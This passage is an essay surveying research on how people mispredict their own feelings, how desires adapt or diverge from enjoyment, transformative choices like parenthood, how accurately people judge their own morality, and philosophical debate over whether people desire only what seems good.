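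Levine and colleagues asked 394 students who had a favourite in the 2008 American presidential election to predict how they would feel if Barack Obama won. The students' predictions were equally extreme whether the question was about their feelings in general or about his victory. Those who later reported their feelings in general had overestimated the effect of the result, and their predictions correlated only 0.30 with their reports. Those who reported their feelings about the victory had not overestimated it, and the correlation was 0.89. In a separate survey, at least three quarters of students who answered the "in general" question said they had thought it was about the election.

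In another study, students predicted how happy they would be in general after a disappointing exam grade, and their predictions were too low by 1.94 points on a nine-point scale. Other students were first asked how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood, and their predictions were too low by only 0.63 points. A review of 84 earlier studies found a similar pattern. People greatly overestimated the emotional effect of events when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay, but otherwise overestimated it only slightly or not at all.

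Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the review had left out studies with contrary results, misclassified others, and combined experimental conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. They also offered other explanations for the new experiments, such as that the extra questions about the exam might have reminded students that they had lives outside it. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered that the extra questions mentioned only the grade, and that students who read them did not expect to think about it any less. They accepted that their critics' corrections would make the error larger in studies that asked about the event itself, but it remained larger in studies that used the standard method.

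Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. They disagree about how much of the measured error comes from people misunderstanding the question, and about whether people also misjudge how strongly they will feel while thinking about the event. The election result is hard to explain away on the second point, but it comes from one vivid public event that students had anticipated for months.

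Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, avoided the problem by using a German survey that never linked its questions to an event. Every year it asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, on an eleven-point scale, and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. People who had recently lost a husband or wife expected to be about 0.6 points below their old level of satisfaction five years later, but by then they had returned to it. People who had recently lost their jobs were also too pessimistic, by about 0.2 points, though they did not fully recover. Newly disabled people were too pessimistic by a similar amount, but that result is statistically weaker.

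So the error persists even when nobody prompts people to think about the event, although it is modest except after widowhood. These people were also predicting their recovery from something that had already happened, which is easier than predicting the effects of something they have only imagined. The newly married are the closest match to people who have just got what they wanted, and they overestimated how satisfied they would be in five years.

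### The size of a feeling and the ranking of options

People can misjudge how strongly they will feel and still choose correctly. Someone might expect to rate a holiday in Italy 9 out of 10 and one in Norway 8, but would actually rate them 7 and 6. Italy would still be the better choice. The assistant professors overestimated the difference tenure would make, but they were probably right that they would rather have it.

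The size of the feeling matters when getting the better option means giving something up. Suppose an assistant professor can secure tenure by giving up her weekends, which would lower her happiness by one point over the same years. She forecasts that tenure will raise it by two and a half points, so the trade seems worthwhile. If the reported figures apply to her, tenure will raise it by only half a point, and she would be better off keeping her weekends. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) similarly note that a buyer who overestimates the pleasure of owning a new car might do better to spend the money on something else.

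Some evidence suggests that people can predict whether they will feel better or worse. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 adults in Australia predict each evening how they would feel the next day. On average, participants overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points out of 100. When they predicted a day ten points better than their own average, it turned out about three points better, so they could tell in advance which days would be better but overestimated the difference. *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports a similar result from a reanalysis of 16 studies, in which people who expected to feel worse than others generally did. Knowing who will feel worse would help a clinic decide which patients to counsel before giving them bad news, but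 it would not help a patient choose between two treatments.

Levine and colleagues argue that people are often right to base decisions on how strongly they will feel at the most intense moments. Bereaved parents may feel much as they used to on most days, but this is no reason to be less careful with their other children. *Using emotion to guide decisions* found that medical students choosing where to train predicted the strength of their feelings better than their frequency or duration, and that the more accurate students were later more satisfied with their programmes. This doesn't show that they had picked the best programme available, because each student attends only one and nobody can compare how she feels there with how she would have felt at the others. Most large decisions have the same problem, so it is much harder to study how well people rank their options than how well they predict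 the strength of a feeling.

### Wanting without liking

Miswanting involves a false belief about what will be enjoyable, so better information should correct it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge studies a different problem, in which people or animals are drawn to something regardless of how much they enjoy it. He calls the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", and argues that different brain systems produce them. This "wanting" is narrower than ordinary desire. For example, a person who plans to see the dentist desires to go but feels no pull towards going.

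Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and researchers use these reactions to judge what rats like. In 1989 Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of rats' brains that drive them to seek rewards. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. The rats also came to dislike a sweet taste, gaping at it, after the researchers paired it with illness, although they had no appetite for food before or after.

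In the opposite case, wanting rises but liking does not. Electrical stimulation of one part of the brain makes some rats eat greedily, but Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that it did not make them like the food more. If anything, they showed more signs of disgust. Mice with a mutation that raises their dopamine levels run more eagerly towards a sweet reward without seeming to enjoy it more. There is some human evidence too. Marco Leyton and colleagues gave cocaine users a drink that temporarily lowers dopamine. The users craved cocaine less, but they reported as much euphoria from it as before and took as much of it.

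Berridge and Terry Robinson think that addictive drugs can make the wanting system permanently more sensitive, so that an addict craves a drug more but enjoys it no more, or even less. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could then predict exactly how little pleasure the next dose would bring and still crave it just as strongly. He could not use the strength of his craving to judge how much he would enjoy the dose.

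It is less clear how far this applies to ambition, love or the wish for a bigger house. Most of the evidence concerns food and drugs, and a rat's facial expressions are an indirect measure of pleasure. People's long-term plans also depend on beliefs and reasons in a way that a rat's appetite does not. But a person who keeps checking their phone without enjoying it has a version of the same problem.

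### Wants that adjust to circumstances

People who recover from a setback often do so partly by ceasing to want what they have lost. This looks like good news in the forecasting studies, but the philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), treats it as a reason to distrust people's wants. His title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes a belief about the grapes, while Elster is interested in the wider tendency to stop preferring whatever is out of reach, which he calls adaptive preference formation. He asks why a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants if those wants depend on what people can get.

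Elster distinguishes this from deliberately changing one's own desires. Someone who sees that they will never be famous and decides on reflection to care less about fame has done something sensible and perhaps admirable. The fox has made no such decision and does not know why he no longer wants grapes. The outward result may be the same, so other people will find it hard to tell which has happened. Earlier experiments on introspection suggest that the person may find it hard too.

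The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. He cites a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but under 3% of the widows did, even though widows were generally more deprived. Sen thinks that people who live with lasting hardship learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to limit their desires to what seems possible. A government that judged need by their complaints would conclude that the most deprived people needed the least help.

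In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women she met or learned about in India. One, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her, and seems to have thought the abuse was painful but part of a woman's lot. Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water did not think their situation was unjust until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Nussbaum concludes that a just society should secure certain things for everyone, including health, education and safety from violence, whether or not people currently ask for them.

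If simple subjectivism is true, it is hard to say what was wrong before the women in Andhra Pradesh began to complain. Their change of mind gives Nussbaum some support, but it followed a programme designed to make people dissatisfied, which is not a neutral test of what they really wanted. Her stronger argument is that dirty water makes people ill whatever they think about it.

Several philosophers object that calling such desires defective is disrespectful to the people who have them. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan discusses women in a religious community in Delhi who live in seclusion and wear the veil. Many of them dislike parts of this life, but they also gain standing and security from it, and they know what they would lose by leaving. Narayan argues that they accept the restrictions as part of a bargain, which outsiders miss when they see only brainwashing. Similarly, a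 woman who accepts low pay because she would lose her job if she complained may want higher pay as much as anyone.

Elizabeth Barnes raises a related objection about disability. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and others often attribute this to adaptation. But dismissing their reports for that reason assumes that disability is bad for people, which is the point at issue. The German survey may show that disabled people recover better than they expected or that they have lowered their standards, and satisfaction scores alone cannot distinguish the two.

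In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader tries to keep the concept of adaptive preferences without disrespecting the people who have them. She applies the term to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up under better ones. Such a person may be thinking clearly about the choices open to her, so the right response is to improve those choices and to consult her about how. This answers much of the complaint about disrespect, but someone still has to say what flourishing is, and an outsider who gets that wrong will mistake unfamiliar preferences for adaptive ones.

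### Experiences that change the judge

Adaptation changes what people want after their circumstances change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers people who can see such a change coming and must decide whether to undergo it. She imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say it is wonderful, and that you cannot understand it until you try. They may be right, but becoming vampires has also changed their tastes.

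Paul's main real example is having a first child. Her argument runs as follows.

1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person estimates how good each outcome would be for them and how likely it is, and picks the option with the best prospects.
2. When people decide whether to have a child, they commonly try to imagine what being a parent would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what this is like before doing it, much as nobody can know the taste of a fruit they have never eaten.
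4. Becoming a parent may also change what a person cares about, so even an accurate forecast would leave open whether to judge the outcome by their present values or by their later ones.
5. People therefore cannot make this choice rationally in the way they usually try to.

The third step resembles the problem that Gilbert and Wilson study, but the fourth is different. An assistant professor who mispredicts how she would feel about being denied tenure can learn from experience that she was wrong. A man who cares only about his work might correctly predict that he would care mostly about his daughter if he had one, and still not know whether his current values or the ones he would have as a father should guide his decision.

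One reply is that people can rely on evidence from others. Someone who has never tasted a fruit can learn that most people enjoy it, and someone deciding whether to have children can ask parents or read surveys of their happiness. Gilbert himself recommends asking people who are living the life you are considering. Paul answers that averages may not apply to a particular person, and that people who choose their future based on averages have given up deciding for themselves. Better evidence about similar people would reduce the first problem. The second objection is less convincing, because people often take advice about important decisions without feeling that somebody else has made them.

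Evidence from others addresses the third step but not the fourth, because parents who say they are glad are judging by their new values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves, and choose the option that does best overall. This makes a rational choice possible again, but only after the person decides how much weight each self deserves. Someone who expects to become cruel and enjoy it has reason to give that later self very little weight, but that reason depends on a judgement about which values are good.

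Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to find out what the new life, and the new self, would be like, instead of asking which life will be more enjoyable. This approach suits an adventurous person better than a cautious one, and curiosity seems a weak reason for having a child, whose interests also count. Other critics point out that people have reasons for and against parenthood that don't depend on what it feels like, such as a promise to a partner or a wish to look after an orphaned niece.

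Elizabeth Harman argues that a choice is not necessarily right just because the person will later be glad of it. Her example is a teenager deciding whether to have a baby now. The girl can reasonably predict that she will love the child and be glad to have had it. Even if she is right, it may still be better for her to wait.

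## How accurately do people judge their own morality?

It is harder for people to check whether they are honest or fair than to check a forecast of their own happiness, which they can do by waiting to see how they feel. Psychologists have tried to test how well people judge their own morality, mostly by comparing how people rate themselves with how they rate others, or with how others rate them. These tests concern character rather than values, but some of the same mistakes could affect judgments of both.

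### Rating oneself above average

In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked nearly 300 people online to rate 30 traits. Ten concerned morality, ten competence and drive, and ten sociability. Half of each set were undesirable. Participants rated how well each trait described them and how well it described the average person, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much so"). They also rated how desirable each trait was.

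| Trait | Self | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5.93 | 4.44 |
| Trustworthy | 6.10 | 4.30 |
| Manipulative | 2.10 | 3.39 |
| Prejudiced | 2.12 | 3.78 |
| Hard-working | 5.71 | 4.44 |
| Sociable | 4.31 | 4.99 |

"Sociable" was the only one of the 30 traits on which participants rated themselves less favourably than the average person.

Self-enhancement means rating oneself more favourably than the evidence supports. Rating oneself above the average person doesn't by itself prove self-enhancement, because people know far more about themselves than about strangers. A woman who remembers years of dealing honestly with others has good grounds for rating her own honesty highly. She knows much less about the average person, so she might sensibly rate that person nearer the middle of the scale, even if she suspects that most people are much like her.

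Tappin and McKay therefore worked out how large a gap this kind of caution could justify. They reasoned that a person's own character is evidence about other people's, because most people are fairly typical. The more alike people are, the stronger this evidence is. The following example applies their correction to the group's average ratings for "honest".

1. Measure how alike people are. For each participant, Tappin and McKay found the straight line that best predicted the group's average self-ratings on the ten moral traits from that participant's own. On average the line had a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of 0.61. A slope of 0 would have meant that one person's self-ratings were no guide to anyone else's.
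2. Predict the rating of the average person, P, from the self-rating, S. The equation is P = 0.85 × S + 0.61. A self-rating of 5.93 gives 0.85 × 5.93 + 0.61 = 5.65, but participants rated the average person only 4.44.
3. Turn the equation round, to find the self-rating, I, that would fit the rating participants gave to others, O. The equation becomes I = (O − 0.61) ÷ 0.85, which gives (4.44 − 0.61) ÷ 0.85 = 4.51. Participants rated themselves about 1.4 points higher than this.

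Tappin and McKay's version of the last equation divides O by 0.85 and then adds 0.61, which does not correctly reverse the first equation. It gives 5.83 for "honest", so the actual self-rating of 5.93 would look almost justified. The error doesn't affect their conclusions, which depend on how steeply ratings rise from the least to the most desirable traits. Adding the wrong constant to every rating does not change that steepness.

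For each extra point in a trait's desirability, participants' moral self-ratings rose by 0.76 points and their moral ratings of the average person by 0.21. If participants had only been cautious about rating strangers, their self-ratings would have risen by 0.25, so caution explains very little of the gap. It explains slightly more of the gap for competence and drive, and all of it for sociability. People differ a lot in how sociable they say they are, so their own sociability is a poor guide to other people's. Nearly everyone describes their own morals in the same very positive terms, but participants did not allow for this when they rated others.

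For 90% of participants, the gap on moral traits was larger than caution could justify. The figure for sociability was 50%, about what one would expect if people had no general bias.

### Too kind to themselves or too harsh on others

The correction shows that participants' ratings of themselves and of the average person are inconsistent, but not which ratings are wrong. According to the second step, participants rated the average person's honesty 1.2 points too low. According to the third, they rated their own honesty 1.4 points too high, which is another way of describing the same mismatch. Tappin and McKay prefer to describe it as self-inflation because that matches the usual idea of self-enhancement, but the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer that description. They infer what the average person is like only from what participants said about themselves. People underrate others if those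 self-descriptions are accurate, but if everyone is flattering themselves, the ratings of others may be closer to the truth.

Some evidence suggests that people judge others more harshly as a group than as individuals. In *Absolute moral perceptions of the self and others* (2026), participants estimated how people behave and said what behaviour marks the line between moral and immoral. They placed themselves clearly above the line and the other participants, as a group, below it. But they placed a randomly selected member of that group above the line, even when they knew nothing about that person. They expected to feel worse about being cynical towards an individual than towards a group. "The average person" is also an abstraction, so Tappin and McKay's participants may have judged it more harshly than they would have judged a real stranger. Participants in the 2026 research still judged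 themselves more favourably than they judged other individuals.

Tappin and McKay suggest that a low opinion of strangers may be prudent, since trusting a dishonest person can do more harm than mistrusting an honest one. This better explains why people act cautiously than why they think badly of strangers, since a cyclist can lock her bicycle without believing that most passers-by are thieves.

The size of the effect also varies. Ding and Sugiura (2024), in *The psychological mechanisms of the better-than-average effect*, surveyed 678 Japanese adults in their twenties, who rated themselves as less immoral than others of their age and sex. But they did not rate themselves higher on positive moral traits, and they considered themselves less competent than others. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* describes experiments in which people also consistently thought they were less evil than others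 but no more moral. For example, they predicted that they would feel worse than other people after giving away only $1 of $6. Tappin and McKay's participants favoured themselves on both kinds of trait, so the belief that one is less bad than other people seems to be more widespread than the belief that one is better.

People who feel morally superior do not seem to behave better. In a later study, Tappin and McKay found that this feeling was unrelated to how trustworthy or fair people were in economic games. In a 2014 study by Sedikides and colleagues, cited by Sun and Schwitzgebel, prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on every prosocial trait except obeying the law. They were probably wrong about how they compare, but they too may have underrated other people rather than overrated themselves.

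### Ratings by people who know them

Moral self-ratings can be inflated and still be informative. If everyone overrates themselves by the same amount, the ratings still rank people correctly. To check the ranking, researchers compare each person's self-rating with ratings by people who know that person.

*Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports a survey of pairs of people who knew each other well, focusing on honesty-humility, which covers qualities such as sincerity and fairness, and guilt proneness, the tendency to feel bad about doing wrong. Self-ratings agreed moderately well with the other person's ratings, even after the researchers allowed for agreement that could arise simply because the two people were alike and each assumed the other was like themselves. People who scored low on these traits, by their own ratings or the other person's, were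 also more likely to commit delinquent acts and behave badly at work.

Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion. They studied 458 people and separated moral impressions into three parts:

- shared moral character, which is what a person and their acquaintances agree on
- moral identity, which is how the person alone sees their own morality
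- moral reputation, which is how the acquaintances alone see it.

Suppose Anna and her friends all consider her generous, but only Anna thinks she is fair and only her friends think she is loyal. Anna's belief that she is fair is part of her moral identity, and her friends' belief that she is loyal is part of her reputation.

Pringle and colleagues also allowed for people's tendency to rate anybody favourably. They concluded that this tendency strongly influences moral impressions, and that most of what remains depends on who is judging. But the part that people agreed on did seem to reflect something real, because those who scored higher on it were more respected and gave away more money in a laboratory game. People with a higher moral identity instead attached more importance to various moral principles. Perhaps people who care a lot about morality tend to assume that they are moral.

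The two studies may differ partly because "moral" is a vaguer term than "sincere" or "prone to guilt". In an example from Sun and Schwitzgebel, a judge who cares only about compassion and fairness ranks two people differently from one who also cares about respect for authority and purity, although neither has misread anyone's behaviour.

Agreement between friends is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Sun and Schwitzgebel say that the ideal person to ask is someone who knows you well but does not particularly like you. Such people are hard to find, and research participants tend to nominate people who think well of them. On the whole, these acquaintances rate participants even more favourably than the participants rate themselves.

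Sun and Schwitzgebel also suspect that self-ratings sometimes rank worse people above better ones. A man who knows little about sexism may think he is free of it, while a less sexist man who understands it better notices traces of it in himself. People with high standards may likewise judge themselves more severely than people content to be mediocre. This probably happens in some cases, but it can't be the usual pattern for honesty or guilt, because the survey of pairs found that people who gave themselves low ratings behaved worse than others.

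Ratings of general character are also weak evidence of whether people notice how they are behaving at a given moment. In a talk called *Personality Evaluated*, Sun (2021) described a study in which observers listened to unobtrusive audio recordings of 217 people's daily lives and rated their behavior. When people thought they were being kind rather than rude, the observers did not necessarily agree. The observers were not always right, because a listener may miss a smile or a private joke. But friends, who have more of this context, also notice faults that people overlook in themselves. When Sun asked 463 people and their friends to name those people's worst traits, the friends were more likely to mention moral failings, such as being selfish or manipulative.

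Being kind involves both what a person means by a remark, which that person knows, and how it feels to hear it, which a friend knows. So neither of them can judge alone whether the person is kind.

### Predicting other people's moral judgements

People could disagree with others about their own behaviour and still know what others think of it. For *Morally questionable actors' meta-perceptions are accurate but overly positive*, Lees, Young and Waytz (2022) asked Americans to describe a time when they had done something bad for a good reason. More than half of the 122 accounts in their largest study involved lying. To avoid a fight, one person had lied to their spouse about something they had eaten.

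The writers rated their own motives, such as loyalty, anger and self-interest, and how harmful and wrong the act they described was. They also predicted how the average reader would answer the same questions. Lees and colleagues then gave the accounts to 256 other people, who each read and rated nine.

The writers could partly predict what readers would think. When readers rated one motive or quality a point higher than another, the writers had predicted a difference of about a quarter of a point on average. Some of this accuracy came from knowing how people who do such things are usually seen. After Lees and colleagues adjusted for that, the figure fell to 0.17 points, so the writers also knew something about how their own stories would come across.

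The writers expected readers to judge them more harshly than they judged themselves, but readers were even harsher than they expected. The writers overestimated how far readers would credit them with good motives and underestimated how wrong readers would think the act was. Their largest error was about harm, which readers rated as much more severe than the writers had predicted.

They also overestimated how clearly readers would see their motives. Their predictions of what readers would think were much closer to their own account of why they had acted than to what readers actually thought. People who considered their own act immoral predicted somewhat more accurately, possibly because they had fewer excuses to explain.

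In everyday life, people may predict others' judgements less well than this. The readers knew only what the writers chose to tell them and had no stake in what happened. A spouse who discovers a lie has other evidence and may not accept that there was a good reason for it. Lees and colleagues warn that their results probably do not apply to the victims of such acts, whose opinion often matters most.

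### Why nobody can measure overall goodness

All these researchers compare one opinion with another, or with a small sample of behaviour. A direct test would compare people's self-ratings with how moral they really are. Sun and Schwitzgebel argue that no current method can measure how moral someone is, even if everyone agreed on which traits are good.

One problem is how to combine a person's traits into an overall moral judgment. There may be no fact about whether a stingy but fair person is more moral than a generous person who plays favourites. Sun and Schwitzgebel accept that rough comparisons are possible, since Stalin was clearly worse than Martin Luther King. But most people who wonder how they compare with their colleagues need much more precise comparisons.

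The available methods also have practical problems. People know more about themselves than anyone else does, but they have the strongest motive to misread or misreport the evidence. Job applicants rate themselves as considerably more sincere and fair than people do when nothing depends on the answer. Friends may be reluctant to tell researchers about a person's faults.

Watching what people do rarely reveals why they do it, even though it seems more objective. A vegetarian may avoid meat only for their own health. Researchers often treat keeping a bonus payment instead of donating it as a sign of selfishness, but in one study that Sun and Schwitzgebel cite, 47% of online workers said they would keep it mainly because they needed the money. Acts that are easy to observe, such as lying about a coin flip in a laboratory, may have little to do with how someone treats their family. More revealing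 acts, such as donating a kidney, are too rare to distinguish between ordinary people. Brain scans and genetic tests are hard to fake, but nobody knows how to use them to measure a person's overall goodness.

Many people who say they are more honest than average are presumably right. To show that a particular person overrates his own morality, psychologists would need to know how moral he is. For this reason, Liang et al. (*Swiss Psychology Open*) call people's sense of superiority a belief rather than a bias or an error.

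Tappin and McKay's result still holds in a limited form despite this objection, because showing that most people's ratings of themselves and others are inconsistent does not require a true score for anyone. The ratings could be consistent if people define morality differently, since a scrupulous taxpayer and a generous friend could each be more moral than average by their own standard. Tappin and McKay answer that people who define morality to suit themselves should expect others to do the same, and should therefore rate others more highly. This is a good defence of the charge of inconsistency, but it fits the idea that people underrate others at least as well as it fits the idea that they overrate themselves.

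Researchers can't show that someone is wrong to feel like a good person, but they can check what he says about specific behaviour. If he says he never shouts at his children, for example, a single recording could prove him wrong.

### From character to values

Some of these findings probably apply to values as well. People can interpret "success" or "family" in whatever way suits them, just as they can with "fair". A father who works late every night may count the hours as devotion to his children. Feeling morally superior also predicts little about how someone behaves, at least in economic games, so feeling sure that one's values are good may be equally poor evidence that they are.

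But judging one's character usually means asking how well one meets a standard one already accepts, while judging one's values means asking whether the standard is right. Tappin and McKay's participants agreed that honesty was desirable, rating it 6.55 out of 7, and disagreed only about who was honest. A woman who prides herself on telling people exactly what she thinks of them may be right that she is unusually honest but wrong that this kind of honesty is worth the pain it causes.

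People can also be more modest about their character than about their values. A liar can admit to being dishonest and still believe in honesty, but nobody can hold a value without endorsing it. The argument from inconsistency does not apply to values either. It works for honesty because nearly everyone claims the same virtue. A pacifist and a soldier may each think their own values are better than most people's, and at least one of them may be wrong, but neither is being inconsistent.

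Friends are also less useful for judging a person's values than for judging their conduct. They can remind someone of a forgotten lie, but if they say that ambition is a poor thing to live for, they are only offering another opinion. They may also share the person's values. Sun and Schwitzgebel note that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, seems to have thought highly of his fellow Nazis' moral character. He may have been right that they were loyal and hard-working, but he was wrong to think their cause was good.

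## Why do a person's own desires look good to that person?

Many philosophers hold that people desire only what they see as good in some way, a thesis called the guise of the good. They would say that Eichmann, who thought the cause he served was good, could hardly have pursued it otherwise. If the thesis is true, people's desires look good to them because seeing something as good is part of desiring it. If it is false, we need a psychological explanation, and psychologists have found several ways in which people come to approve of what they already favour.

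### The guise of the good

The thesis goes back to Plato and Aristotle. According to a survey called *The Guise of the Good*, "good" here covers whatever a person sees, rightly or wrongly, as pleasant, beautiful, beneficial or simply the lesser evil. It need not mean morally good. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, points out that psychopaths are not counterexamples to the thesis, since they may pursue what they think is good in some nonmoral way.

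The main argument for the thesis is that it explains why people's desires make their actions understandable. We understand someone who puts drops in her tired eyes because we can see why it seemed worth doing. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but has no use for it and sees nothing good about having it. Most people would doubt that they had understood him. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios. If a desire is only a disposition to act, this man desires to turn on radios, but he seems more like a faulty machine. Defenders of the thesis conclude that he doesn't desire to turn on radios, because he sees nothing good in doing it.

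Critics reply with examples of people who want things they think are bad. Michael Stocker, who called the thesis "clearly and simply false" in 1979, takes this approach, as Yao (2019) describes in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*. Someone in a foul or desperate mood, for instance, may want to destroy something they treasure because destroying it would be bad.

Velleman (1992), in a paper also called *The Guise of the Good*, imagines being in such despair that he smashes crockery. He isn't trying to feel better, because that strikes him as ridiculous. If smashing things seemed like a good idea, he would avoid it.

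Velleman supports the example by comparing desire with belief. Belief aims at truth, so nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", although anyone can imagine it. If desire aimed at the good in the same way, nobody could want something while thinking of it as bad. But people do, so Velleman concludes that desire has no such aim. People can desire anything that seems attainable, and they can desire it without judging it good, just as they can daydream about something without judging it real. He adds that small children want things before they have any idea of what is worth wanting.

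One reply is to find something good that the person was after. Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost* declares, "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe suggested that he might value the freedom of refusing to submit. Velleman objects that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan", who still loves good things such as liberty and glory. The reply is also too easy, because with enough ingenuity we can find some good in anything a person wants.

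Other defenders limit the thesis. In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz defends it against cases in which people act for the sake of the bad. According to the survey, he thinks a perverse person acts on the non-rational appeal of being contrary, not for reasons. Gregory discusses a rival thesis, that people desire to act only in ways they believe they have reason to act. The rival thesis fits the man in despair better, since he thinks smashing crockery makes sense but doesn't think it is good.

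A more promising reply is that what a person desires *seems* good to them, whether or not they believe it is. In a well-known optical illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good* (Hawkins, 2008) applies a similar idea to an exhausted mother who, for a moment, wants to drown her crying baby in the bath. She doesn't believe this would be good, and the thought disturbs her, but Hawkins thinks something about it still seems good to her in that moment. On this view, young children can have desires too, because a thing can seem good to them in a simple way before they have the concept of goodness.

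This reply handles the examples well, but it makes "seems good" mean nearly the same as "attracts her". Velleman warns against reading a judgement into such phrases, since a man who "finds his dinner indigestible" may only have a cramp and not be judging the dinner at all. Yao argues that people can desire only what human beings find naturally attractive, which includes things that don't appear good. That would explain why wanting a saucer of mud is baffling and wanting revenge is not. The examples do refute the claim that people believe everything they want is good, but whether every desire involves at least an appearance of goodness is still in dispute.

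### What the thesis would mean for self-criticism

The thesis allows for bad desires and for criticism of them. Tenenbaum compares a bad desire to a belief held on too little evidence. Someone who believes a rumour without checking it has failed by belief's own standard, which is truth. In the same way, someone who wants something worthless has failed by desire's own standard, so criticising the desire doesn't require an outside standard.

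People who judge their own desires risk counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Midas had asked whether gold was worth wanting. If desires are appearances of goodness, gold would have seemed good to him because he wanted it. By relying on that impression, he would have been using his desire as evidence that the desire was good. He would have needed independent evidence, such as how other rich kings lived.

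The survey suggests that if desires do present things as good, they are unlikely to mislead people systematically. This may be a reason to give ordinary desires some trust. But eyesight is generally reliable too, and nearly everyone still sees the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal. Similarly, people could be right to want food and company but consistently wrong about how much fame is worth.

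The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people call "good" whatever they desire. This version of the thesis, like simple subjectivism, gives no independent standard that a desire could fail to meet, so there would be nothing to criticise.

If Velleman is right, people can want something without seeing it as good, which should make it easier to question their desires. According to Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, the philosopher Bernard Williams similarly thought that moving from wanting something to thinking it good takes an "extra step". People seem to take this step very readily, and research on moral judgement suggests some reasons why.

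### Finding reasons afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that people usually reach moral judgements through a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, then look for reasons to support them. He compares them to a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge seeking the truth. He accepts that people sometimes change their minds by thinking alone, but believes they do so more often through the influence of others.

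Haidt's best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral judgement after running out of reasons for it. He and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then dropped their reasons but still said it was wrong.

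Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) objected that many people don't believe the story. People can reasonably doubt that siblings could commit incest without hurting each other, even if an experimenter says that no one was hurt. Others think that incest is wrong in itself, which is also a reason to condemn what the siblings did. Once Royzman and colleagues excluded people who held either view, hardly anyone was dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) replied that agreeing with a reason when a researcher suggests it doesn't show that the judgement was based on it. Few of their participants thought of harm unprompted, agreed that it mattered and applied the same standard to other cases. When they excluded only people whose reasons passed stricter tests like these, they found dumbfounding again.

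Dumbfounding is therefore probably real, but how common it is depends on what researchers accept as a reason. Being unable to explain a judgement also doesn't show that it is wrong, since most people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why. Haidt's more important claim is that people judge first and find reasons afterwards. This could be true even of people with excellent reasons, because reasons found afterwards can still be good ones. If he is right about people's own desires too, being able to defend a desire is little evidence that it is good. Some participants in the Swedish choice-blindness survey, for instance, argued fluently for opinions they had just rejected.

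People may also adjust their view of the facts to fit their moral judgments. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, studied moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several, and real disputes, such as the one over capital punishment. The more inherently immoral participants thought an act was, the less likely they thought it was to do any good. For example, someone who believes that execution is wrong in itself will also tend to believe that it doesn't deter murder. This spares people a difficult choice, because the right act then also appears to be the useful one. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, call this moral coherence and argue that it makes political conflict worse.

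A correlation like this could arise simply because people call an act immoral when they expect it to do harm. Liu and Ditto therefore also had people read essays arguing that capital punishment is inherently right or inherently wrong. The essays contained no information about its effects, but they changed readers' beliefs about its benefits and harms. This suggests that moral views can influence factual ones, although some readers may have assumed that a writer who defended capital punishment also knew that it worked.

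The same habit would weaken one of the few checks people have on their own aims, which is to ask what would happen if they succeeded. A father who thinks it right to push his daughter into medicine will probably also expect her to be happy as a doctor. He may then take her expected happiness as further evidence that he is right. But Liu and Ditto studied opinions about public questions and imaginary emergencies, so their findings may apply less to a father whose daughter can tell him that she is miserable.

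### The good true self

Many people believe that everyone has a true self, the deepest and most authentic part of them. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) found that people tend to think this part is good. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans after reviewers approved their research plan.

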